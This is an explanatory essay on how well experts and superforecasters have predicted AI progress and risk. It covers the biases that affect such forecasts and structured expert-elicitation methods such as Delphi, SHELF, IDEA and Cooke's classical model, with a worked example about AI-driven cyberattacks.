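Businesses and consumers adopted some AI products more slowly than the makers hoped. Observer reports that web browsers with built-in AI agents struggled to find users, and that a system for buying Walmart goods through ChatGPT had disappointing results. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026, and he considers that forecast right so far. The underestimates are mostly of test scores and revenue, so they are weak evidence that forecasts of AI's wider effects are too low.

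### Bias or one surprising period?

The XPT's four AI outcomes can look like four separate failures. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply that the chance of all four happening was

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 1 in 32,000

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 on the domain experts' forecasts. But the same improvements in language models raised all of the scores. At the other extreme, if the least likely outcome could only happen together with the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of that one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6%, or about 1 in 12, for the domain experts. The true figure lies somewhere between these extremes, so the experts' record on these questions could be bad luck, but that is a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters' record.

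LEAP's panelists erred in the same direction three years later, when the earlier surprises were public knowledge. Because these forecasters had a chance to learn, their errors are better evidence of bias than another miss from 2022 would be. But their errors may share a cause too, since AI progress stayed on its faster trend throughout.

The timing of the scoring exaggerates the pattern. If a model gets 33% in 2025, a forecast that the best score will be 14% in 2026 is already wrong, because the best score can't fall, but a forecast of 90% can't be proved too high until the deadline. Early scoring therefore finds the forecasts that were too low before the ones that were too high. Most of the LEAP forecasts in Todd's comparison were for the end of 2026, and he published it in October. Epoch AI's survey and the XPT's questions about the three test scores don't have this problem, because the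 organisers waited for fixed deadlines. The XPT's olympiad question does, because the organisers asked in which year AI would win gold and could score the answers as soon as AI reached that standard. If progress had been slower, the question would still be open and missing from the record.

Exponential growth bias could explain some of the low forecasts, but researchers have not tested for it in AI experts. They could test for it by asking each expert, at different points in a survey, how long the METR time horizon will take to double and what it will be in two years. If an expert starts from a time horizon of one hour, expects it to double every four months and predicts 10 hours, she has underestimated exponential growth, because her own rate implies 64. If she instead expects a doubling every seven months and predicts 11 hours, her prediction matches her rate, and any error lies in her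 view of how fast AI is improving.

The two errors need different corrections. The first expert should keep her growth rate and redo the calculation. The second should reconsider her rate if recent data show faster growth, but she should not also raise her answer to correct for past forecasts that were too low. Those forecasts were too low largely because growth sped up, and the new rate already includes that.

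## Who is asked, and what the experts have at stake

Suppose an AI researcher forecasts that machines will be able to do all human work within ten years. She may have entered the field because she already expected this (selection). She may own shares in a company that benefits if investors believe it (motivation). Or she may be repeating what everyone in her laboratory thinks (conformity). Critics call all of these "expert bias", but they have different remedies. A survey organiser can address selection by inviting a wider range of people, motivation by asking them to declare their interests, and conformity by collecting their answers before they see anyone else's.

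### Who becomes an expert

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI researchers probably predict human-level AI too early. A person's forecast depends partly on what she knows and partly on her general optimism about technology. Optimists are more likely to choose a career in AI, and people who think human-level AI is close are more likely to specialise in AGI. The field therefore has a higher proportion of optimists than a random group of equally well-informed people would.

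In a collection of past predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers expected it several decades earlier than people outside the field. AI Impacts treats these gaps as rough upper limits on the bias, because part of each gap may come from specialists knowing more.

It attributes most of the bias to the specialists because there are so few of them. Suppose one person in ten enters the field and expects AI in 20 years, while the other nine expect it in 40. If the average of 38 years is right, the specialists' estimate is 18 years too early and everyone else's is two years too late.

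Nobody has shown that the average of everyone would be right, though, and the samples were tiny. The collection's statements since 2000 included 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and 12 from everyone else. Sarma and colleagues also say that expert surveys select for optimists, but they cite AI Impacts for this, so it isn't independent evidence. In recent years, experts' short-range forecasts have more often been too cautious, which doesn't support correcting forecasts by decades.

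People can also enter a field because they are worried. In the XPT, 42% of the domain experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and concern about AI is common among its members.

This difference could in principle explain the whole gap between the experts' 3% for extinction caused by AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Suppose that everyone who had been to a meetup gave more than 3%, and that the non-attenders in both groups gave the same spread of answers. Then 86% of non-attenders (50/58) would fall below the experts' median, and 55% (50/91) would fall below the superforecasters' median. A group could easily have 55% of its answers below 0.38% and 86% below 3%.

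The actual attendees must have varied more than this, and the 42% includes experts on subjects other than AI, so the calculation shows only what is possible. It also can't show which group is right, because some people start going to meetups after an argument about AI convinces them.

### Who answers

About a fifth of the researchers invited to the first ESPAI in 2016 answered it. The response rate was 15% in 2023, and Portfolio gives 10% for the December 2024 round. Such rates are normal for surveys that invite around 20,000 people, but they leave a lot of room for error. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The figure for everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if no nonrespondents would have said the same, to about 95%, if all of them would have.

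Only evidence about the people who did not respond can narrow that range. In 2023 Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 nonrespondents.

| Group | Likelihood of responding, relative to the average | How the group's answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Industry staff | 61% | Same median for extinction as academics (5%) |
| Women | 66% | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
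| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | No significant effect of citations on HLMI dates |
| People in Asia | 84% | Those who studied there expected HLMI 11 years earlier and had a median of 10% for extinction |

Including more people from Asia would therefore have made the forecast HLMI date earlier and raised the estimated risk. The other differences look small, but the industry researchers who took part may differ from those who didn't. Portfolio reports that the organisers think staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the venues the survey recruits from.

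Worried researchers may have been keener to take part. AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers probably were, but argues that they can't account for the 5% median in 2023:

- The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid respondents $50, which gave people a reason to take part whatever they thought about risk.
- About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people left when they saw the questions about extinction.
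- Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave high numbers, removing them would move the median only to about the 45th percentile of the current answers, which was also 5%.
- People who had thought about the subject little or very little had a median of 5% too.

These are good reasons to trust the median as a summary of what AI researchers say. They are weaker reasons to trust the mean, which was 16% on the most general version of the question, because a small group of very worried people could raise it. But the respondents don't seem to be mostly activists. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them why people worry about future risks from AI, 55% attributed this worry largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

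Some people are missing from the statistics because they refuse to give a probability. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has declined to give a number for extinction caused by AI, though he has said it is less likely than extinction by an asteroid. If sceptics refuse more often than worried people do, lists of experts' "p(doom)" figures will make experts look more worried than they are.

### What forecasters hope for

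People may also forecast what they would like to happen. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, proposed the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict a great technological event will happen just within their own lifetime. He named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had collected public predictions that people would copy their minds into computers. She reportedly found that the forecasters expected this to happen around the time they turned seventy, just soon enough for them to escape death. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Kelly said that nobody had kept the data.

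Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. For 55 of these, they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of those 55 predicted dates (22%) were within five years of the forecaster's estimated death. If the differences had been spread evenly across 30 years on either side, about 17% would have been that close by chance, so these predictions give the law little support.

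AI Impacts used a different test on a later version of the data, correlating forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI shortly before their own death, a 30-year-old might expect to wait 50 years and a 60-year-old only 20, so the correlation would be strongly negative. The actual correlation was −0.017.

These tests rule out only one kind of wishful thinking. A researcher may care more about seeing human-level AI during her career than before her death, and such AI wouldn't necessarily save her life. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Researchers could try this with ESPAI's published answers, although people who expect AI soon might be optimistic for other reasons.

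Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. It was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. A date in that range is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody can prove her wrong during her career.

They also concluded, from a misread spreadsheet column, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. People still repeat this finding. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, with both researchers' agreement, that the column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Five people, including Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups.

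Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field:

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Experts' and outsiders' forecasts differed in the direction we would expect if optimists were more likely to enter the field, but experts' greater knowledge could have the same effect. The data are also sparse. More recent surveys don't fit the joke, since the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence in ESPAI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

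### Money and reputation

The head of an AI company will find it easier to raise money and hire staff if people expect powerful AI soon. Warning of AI's dangers may advertise the power of the company's products, or encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but it may also bring restrictions on the company itself. Critics have interests too. A safety organisation can raise more money if donors fear a catastrophe, and a professor known for calling AI overhyped may damage her reputation if she changes her mind.

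Almost any forecast about AI suits somebody, so pointing out a motive does not refute it. If a company leader and a critic both stand to gain from what they say, readers should ask both for evidence that others can check.

ESPAI offers a partial test of whether employers influence forecasts. In 2023 the median respondent in both industry and academia gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. The medians for an extremely good outcome were 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia. These differences are small, but academics may also have financial ties to companies, and the sample probably included too few staff of the leading AI companies, who have the most at stake.

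Survey organisers can have interests too. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 ESPAI. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please any funder because it has found funding easily, but readers have only its word for this. Grace and colleagues provided a better safeguard by registering their analysis in advance and publishing the anonymised answers, so that readers can check the results.

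### What colleagues think

Experts who read the same papers and talk to one another are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose each person's error has a variance of *σ*² and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *ρ*. If *n* people's forecasts are averaged, the variance of the result is

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

Averaging the forecasts of 100 independent people reduces the variance to a hundredth of *σ*². With a correlation of only 0.2 between people, averaging reduces it to about a fifth of *σ*², roughly the same as averaging five independent forecasts.

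Forecasters who see one another's numbers may make even more similar forecasts, which is called herding. The XPT's organisers gave participants seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI. Four were exactly 5%, close to the experts' eventual median. One participant, who had estimated 22%, suspected that others had treated earlier estimates of about 10% as the most extreme view and had not wanted to go higher. Another recalled that about an eighth of his group had copied Carlsmith's argument and put in their own numbers.

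These are anecdotes, and people who move towards others' estimates may have learned something from them. The tournament also produced evidence against strong herding. Experts and superforecasters argued for months but still disagreed widely at the end. Among the superforecasters alone, the highest estimated probability of extinction caused by AI was about 100 billion times the lowest. To measure how much earlier estimates influence later ones, organisers could show a randomly chosen half of the panel a list of mostly low figures and the other half a list of mostly high ones.

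People can also conform to what they imagine their colleagues think. In the 2023 ESPAI, 44% of those asked said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. The respondents' dates were spread over many decades, so some of these people were probably mistaken about how typical their views were.

Anonymity can reduce the pressure to agree by making it easier to contradict a senior colleague. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which the research group MIT FutureTech had 272 experts anonymously rate 24 AI risks in three rounds. The experts saw their peers' reasoning between rounds but still disagreed when asked for their top three concerns, and no more than 27% named any one risk. However, experts who answer anonymously can still anchor on a number they have seen.

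### Knowledge of AI and skill at forecasting

Armstrong and Sotala suggest that AI researchers may forecast badly not only because they lack feedback, but also because progress that needs new ideas is harder to predict than progress that needs only work and money. Companies can reasonably estimate when a video game will be finished, but mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a major problem. An AI researcher may know exactly what is wrong with current systems and still have no idea how long it will take to find the insight needed to fix it.

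The risk of catastrophe also depends on how governments would respond and whether people could fight back. Someone who trains language models has no special knowledge of either.

Superforecasters, by contrast, may not know enough about AI to notice when an old pattern has stopped applying. They earned their records mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, where the news gives useful background and past cases often supply base rates. One superforecaster in the XPT recalled that many others had suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

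Readers also cannot correct for this by assuming that superforecasters always expect slow progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a LEAP survey from spring 2026 that asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster gave an even chance of this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

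### Choosing a panel

Nobody knows which kind of skill matters most for long-range questions about AI, so organisers should recruit AI researchers from universities and leading companies, practised forecasters, and specialists in fields AI might affect, such as labour markets or disease. Organisers may have to approach company researchers directly, because lists of published authors miss many of them.

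Choosing people from different employers doesn't guarantee a range of views. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), MIT FutureTech's panel came from industry, academia, government and civil society in 37 countries, but its members specialise in assessing AI risk. They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody took further action. They may be right, but people who think the risks are negligible seldom make a career of studying them. A panel should also include AI researchers and forecasters who work on other things.

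Organisers should record each member's employer, funding, financial stake in AI companies and ties to movements such as effective altruism. They should also say how they found the members, how many people declined, and how many took part but refused to give a probability. Readers could then check whether the answers vary with any of these. For example, if experts with and without shares in AI companies give similar dates, the shares are probably not the main influence.

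They should then report each group's results separately. If LEAP's organisers pooled everyone's answers, for example, the public would make up 78% of the panel and largely determine the median.

Organisers can also divide a panel too finely. Only 29 AI experts answered the XPT's question about extinction caused by AI by 2100, so splitting them by employer and then by meetup attendance would leave groups of a few people, whose medians could change a great deal with one more answer. Readers might also be able to work out who said what. Organisers should therefore decide beforehand which groups they want to compare and recruit enough people for each. When the groups disagree, a single number for the whole panel is not very informative, because an average of the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% depends heavily on how many of each the organisers recruited.

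## Structured protocols for eliciting expert judgement

A structured protocol sets in advance how panel members will answer, whether they will talk to one another, and how the organisers will combine their answers into one. In an ordinary meeting, the most senior person may speak first, the others may anchor on her number, and the minutes may record an agreement that half the members doubt.

*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five protocols for use in healthcare. Four of them differ mainly in how they handle disagreement among experts. In Delphi, the experts revise their answers anonymously. In the Sheffield method (SHELF), a facilitator helps them agree on one answer. In IDEA, the organisers average the experts' answers after a discussion. In Cooke's classical model, the organisers give more weight to experts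 who did well on test questions.

### Delphi

The RAND research organisation developed Delphi in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual steps:

1. **Experts read the same briefing and answer alone, with written reasons.** They can't anchor on a colleague's number because they haven't seen one.
2. **A facilitator circulates a summary of the estimates and reasons without names.** This reduces conformity, because nobody knows which argument came from the famous professor.
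3. **The experts revise their answers alone.** They can change their minds without embarrassment. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers settle.

The summary still gives the experts a number to anchor on, so if their answers move closer together, they may have learned something or just shifted towards the middle.

The psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people who had no contact with each other in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Many of the participants were students answering factual questions, so the results may not apply to experts forecasting decades ahead.

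Delphi is also slow. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months. An official assessment of accident risks at five American nuclear plants also relied on expert elicitation. It involved several hundred experts and took several years.

### SHELF

Statisticians at the University of Sheffield designed SHELF for uncertain quantities, such as how many patients a new drug will help. Each expert first privately writes down the lowest and highest values she finds plausible. She then gives her median, the value that the answer is equally likely to fall above or below, followed by her quartiles, which split each half in two. Starting with the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people who begin with a best guess tend to anchor on it and stay too close. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank et al., 2022) cites research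 in which experts were so overconfident that as few as 65% of their 95% intervals contained the true value.

The facilitator then fits a curve to each expert's numbers and shows it to her. If the curve gives a 20% chance to something she considers impossible, she can correct her numbers.

Next, the experts see all the curves and discuss them. The facilitator asks them to agree on what a *rational impartial observer* would believe after hearing the discussion. The experts can keep their own views. For example, a doctor who expects the drug to help 60% of patients can accept that an observer who had also heard her colleague's doubts would spread the probability more widely. Asking about the observer is meant to stop experts from defending a number because it is theirs.

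There is some evidence that structured protocols work. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) compares SHELF, equal weights and Cooke's weights on the same elicitation for a clinical trial. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. But one elicitation can't establish that SHELF is generally better, because the result may have depended on the particular experts or on a skilful facilitator.

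### IDEA

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes the steps in order. The organisers first recruit a diverse group of experts, who investigate the problem and answer privately. Everyone then sees the results and discusses them with a facilitator, after which the experts answer privately again. Finally, the organisers combine the second answers mathematically.

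For each quantity, an expert answers four questions in a fixed order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

As in SHELF, asking for the extremes first is meant to prevent anchoring on a best guess. The fourth question addresses overconfidence. People asked for a 90% interval usually make it too narrow, so in IDEA they choose the interval themselves and then say how sure they are that it contains the true value. To compare experts, the organisers rescale every interval to the same confidence level. For example, if an expert gives a low of 20, a high of 50 and a best guess of 30, and is 70% confident, the organisers multiply the distances from the best guess by 90/70, which gives a 90% interval of about 17 to 56.

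Experts use the discussion to share evidence and find out whether they understood the question in the same way. They don't have to agree. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* recommends the protocol partly because it can be run remotely, which makes it affordable for fields such as conservation, where most elicitation is still informal.

Ecologists tested IDEA with 76 people in eight groups, who estimated 14 future events and conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled answers were nearly always closer to the actual outcomes than those of individuals, and discussion made both more accurate. All of these events and conditions were nearer in time and easier to define than advanced AI.

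### Cooke's classical model

With Delphi, SHELF and IDEA, some experts may still be much better than others at judging how much they know. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to measure this ability. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate.

In Cooke's model, the experts also answer test questions (Cooke calls them seed questions) from their own field. For each question, an expert gives three values that she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's bins should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

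Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance:

*C* = P(*χ*² ≥ 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ))

Here *N* is the number of test questions, *s*ᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in bin *i*, *p*ᵢ is the share that should have, and *χ*² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score, *I*, is higher for experts who concentrate their probability in a narrow range, which stops anyone from scoring well overall by always giving very wide intervals.

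An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, or zero if *C* is below a cutoff. The following example has ten test questions and invented results:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| **Weight** | **80%** | **20%** |

Ben gives narrower ranges than Ana, but four of the ten true answers fell outside his 90% intervals, when only one should have. Suppose Ana now gives a 30% chance that AI companies' revenue will pass some figure next year, and Ben gives 80%. With equal weights the combined probability is 55%, and with Cooke's weights it is

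0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%

Calibration usually affects an expert's weight much more than information does. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* describes a twofold difference in information as very noticeable, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds. If two more true answers had fallen outside Ben's intervals, one below and one above, his calibration score would have dropped to about 0.002 and his weight to less than 1%.

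### Do the weights help?

In early comparisons, Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens found Cooke's weights better than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). However, they scored the combined answers using the same formula and questions that had set the weights, so the comparisons did not test how well the weights would work on new questions.

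A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the test questions and score the combined answers on the rest. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments …”* cites a study that did this for every possible split of the questions in 62 elicitations, and presents the results as support for performance weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* covers 33 later elicitations. Performance weights won in 32 of them when scored on the same questions that set the weights, and in 26 when 80% of the questions set the weights and the rest served as the test. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win 26 or more of the 33 only about once in 1,000 times.

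However, the overall score doesn't show that, on the questions held back, the performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but less well calibrated. Someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises could reasonably prefer equal weights. Cooke took part in much of this research, although other researchers have used his data.

Critics doubt that a handful of test questions can separate good experts from lucky ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who argue that ten questions are too few and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Ben's case illustrates the concern, because he had either a fifth of the weight or almost none, depending on two answers.

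In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts. They used data from 530 experts and 580 test questions, randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, and found that the real differences were much larger than those in the shuffled data. So some experts are better than others, at least on average over many panels, but this doesn't show that ten questions will identify the better ones in a particular panel.

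The same study suggests that organisers can gain a lot without weighting experts by their performance. Cooke and colleagues found that, for getting a single best estimate, combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and then taking the median was 46% better than averaging their medians. Adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%.

Evidence from forecasting tournaments also favours selecting for accuracy. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) found that small groups of superforecasters beat crowds about three times their size on geopolitical questions, whether they traded in a prediction market or stated probabilities directly. But the organisers had picked these superforecasters as the top 2% of thousands of forecasters over hundreds of questions.

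Equal weights do well when every member of the panel is reliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports this for panels of language models, where Cooke's weights helped most after researchers added unreliable members. So organisers who choose their experts carefully and have few test questions probably lose little by giving every expert equal weight.

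### Why test questions for AI are hard to find

*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal test question as one whose answer is unknown when the experts respond but will be known later. It should also come from the same field as the real question. Food-safety experts, for example, can be tested on disease statistics that are about to be published, then asked about similar figures that nobody collects.

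AI researchers can be tested on how well they forecast next year's test scores or company revenues. But someone who forecasts test scores well may have no idea whether governments would respond competently to a rogue AI system. Nothing closely similar to that kind of catastrophe happens every year, so forecasts about it can't be tested in the same way. In the XPT, participants' short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risks.

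AI outcomes also tend to be correlated, so an expert who happened to expect one improvement in training may look skilled on ten questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence. In a crude version, if Ana's and Ben's ten questions carry only as much information as three independent ones, *N* in the formula becomes 3. Ana's calibration score rises to 0.97 and Ben's to 0.60, because three questions are too few to show that anyone is badly calibrated. Ben's narrower intervals then give him 55% of the weight.

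Inside knowledge can also help an expert do well on the test questions without being any better at judging uncertainty. For example, an employee of an AI company may have seen the next model's scores before they are public.

### Turning AI test scores into risk estimates

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which researchers at SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, used IDEA, which needs no test questions, to estimate how AI might help criminals. The experts imagined a criminal group trying to create malware for an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts then saw five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, the cybersecurity test. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success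 if that task was the hardest one its AI system could reliably solve.

The estimates rose to 30–35% for the AI systems of the time and 40–65% for a system that could solve the hardest tasks. AI systems improved a lot on Cybench during 2025, so the higher range is now more relevant.

The numbers come from very few people. The organisers invited twenty experts, and seven answered every question. The organisers then dropped two experts because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misread the question. Each task got only 15 minutes, including discussion, and some participants felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their answers each time.

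Discussion can also bring experts' estimates closer together. In the pilot, the first estimates for the easiest task ranged from 25% to 75%. After five minutes of discussion, they ranged from 25.5% to 30%, and the expert who had said 75% now said 30%.

But the experts had worked in two separate groups, and on the harder tasks the groups reached different conclusions. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI system that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that puzzles are too tidy to be good evidence about making real malware. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Both groups had seen the same material, so agreement within a group was a poor sign that its answer was right.

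Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, followed the pilot with a larger study. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. The researchers split the risk into factors such as the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage. With up to ten factors and five levels of AI ability, an expert might have had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and a reason, and then repeat them all. To shorten the task, the researchers left out steps that were at least 85% likely to succeed without AI.

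Each expert worked alone before and after an online workshop led by superforecasters. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the organisers summarised the first answers by their median, so that extreme answers wouldn't dominate, and focused the discussion on the factors where experts disagreed most.

Some answers were still odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for a world without AI. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability, which looks like a failed sensitivity check, unless the expert thought AI ability didn't affect that factor.

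The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, but it ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts seemed to allow for being wrong and others hardly did. However, an expert who disagrees with the group and gives a narrow range may know more than the others.

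The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but argues that publishing them lets other experts see exactly where they disagree. This is a fair defence, though it means the estimates are so far more useful for organising the debate than for settling it.

Lorenz and Fritz found a hidden ambiguity in a question when they repeated the ransomware study with language models playing the experts. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay, but most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, the product of the two figures, which is the average over all successful attacks. Most of the gap between the human and simulated panels disappeared after Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question.

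### Should experts agree, or should organisers average?

Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, note that researchers still disagree about how best to elicit and combine expert judgements. One argument for seeking agreement is that experts often rely on the same evidence. If four of five forecasters have read the same optimistic report, averaging their forecasts counts that report four times. In a discussion they can notice this and count it once. One expert may also know a fact that should change everyone's mind, in which case her judgement should get more than a fifth of the weight.

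Agreement can also come from tiredness, politeness or a forceful colleague. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* argues that committees and Delphi both force experts to agree and so eliminate uncertainty. This is too harsh on Delphi, because its organisers can stop while the experts still disagree, as MIT FutureTech did after three rounds on AI risks. SHELF's facilitators do want the group to give one answer, but that answer can be that an impartial observer would be very uncertain.

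Averaging experts' single-number forecasts can also mislead. If half the panel expects an AI company to earn $100 billion and half expects $1 trillion, the average is $550 billion, which nobody expects. Averaging the experts' probability distributions avoids this because the combined distribution keeps both peaks. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, adds that extreme errors are so common in single-number forecasts that averaging more of the errors may not bring the result closer to any stable value.

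Organisers can get both an average and an agreed answer by collecting private answers after the discussion, averaging them, and only then asking the group to agree on one. If the agreed answer is far from the average, they should ask why and publish both.

### A complete elicitation

The following example applies every step to one AI question. The experts and their numbers are invented. A step counts as *tested* if researchers have found that it improves accuracy on subjects other than AI, alone or as part of a protocol, and as *reasonable* if it is supported only by argument or a few examples. Tests of whether a step improves accuracy are rare, partly because they are expensive. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Prior knowledge elicitation* that such tests require many senior experts to carry out long, unfamiliar tasks.

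**1. Define the outcome (reasonable).** The organisers begin with "How likely is a disastrous AI cyberattack by 2030?" People could disagree about whether that had happened, so the organisers change the question to "How likely is it that, before 1 January 2031, AI agents carry out a cyberattack that causes at least $10 billion of damage within a year?" They add that the agents must choose the targets and break in without a person approving each step, and that three named insurance analysts will decide by majority whether an attack qualifies. The definition should also settle details such as how strong the victim's defences are and how long the criminals have, which participants in the Cybench pilot had to ask about.

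**2. Asking what the experts take the question to mean (reasonable).** Before giving any numbers, each of five experts describes an attack that would only just count and one that would only just fail to. One, an AI researcher, counts attacks in which criminals use a chatbot to write emails. Another, an insurance analyst, adds up the damage from all AI attacks in a year. The organisers then clarify both points for everyone. This takes a few minutes, and it might have let the pilot's organisers keep the answers of the two experts they had to drop.

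**3. Collect private estimates with reasons (tested as part of Delphi and IDEA).** Each expert gives her lowest plausible probability, her highest and then her best guess. The organisers don't ask how confident she is in the range, because no one can observe a single event's true probability. They let experts answer in percentages or as "1 in X", since the scale can change the small probabilities people report. They also ask for the date by which each expert sees a 10% chance of the event, since the question format can change forecasts of timing.

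**4. Check the answers for coherence (reasonable).** The experts have also given probabilities for an attack costing at least $1 billion by the same date, and for a $10 billion attack by the end of 2028. The AI researcher put the $10 billion attack at 40% and the $1 billion attack at 30%. These answers can't both be right, because every attack that costs $10 billion also costs at least $1 billion. When the organisers show her both answers, she realises that for the larger attack she had instead estimated the chance that AI agents would do something serious, which is question substitution. She lowers the 40% to 25%. A superforecaster had given the $10 billion attack 5% for both dates. He decides that two more years should make some difference and raises the later figure to 6%. The organisers keep all the original answers.

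**5. Discuss the reasons (tested).** The facilitator shows the estimates and reasons without names, and asks the group to explain the lowest and highest. The pilot's organisers cite evidence that this kind of discussion makes answers more accurate. One reason for a high estimate is that thousands of firms depend on the same software suppliers, so an attack on one supplier could spread to all of those firms. One reason for a low estimate is that most firms can restore their systems from backups within days. A security researcher hadn't thought about shared suppliers, and the AI researcher hadn't thought about backups.

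The group can probably meet online. Cruickshank (2018), in *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter*, asked university students about subjects such as basketball attendance and the weather, using online questionnaires and face-to-face interviews. She found no significant difference where the two were directly comparable. But she studied individual answers rather than group discussions, and her study was small, so it may have missed a real difference.

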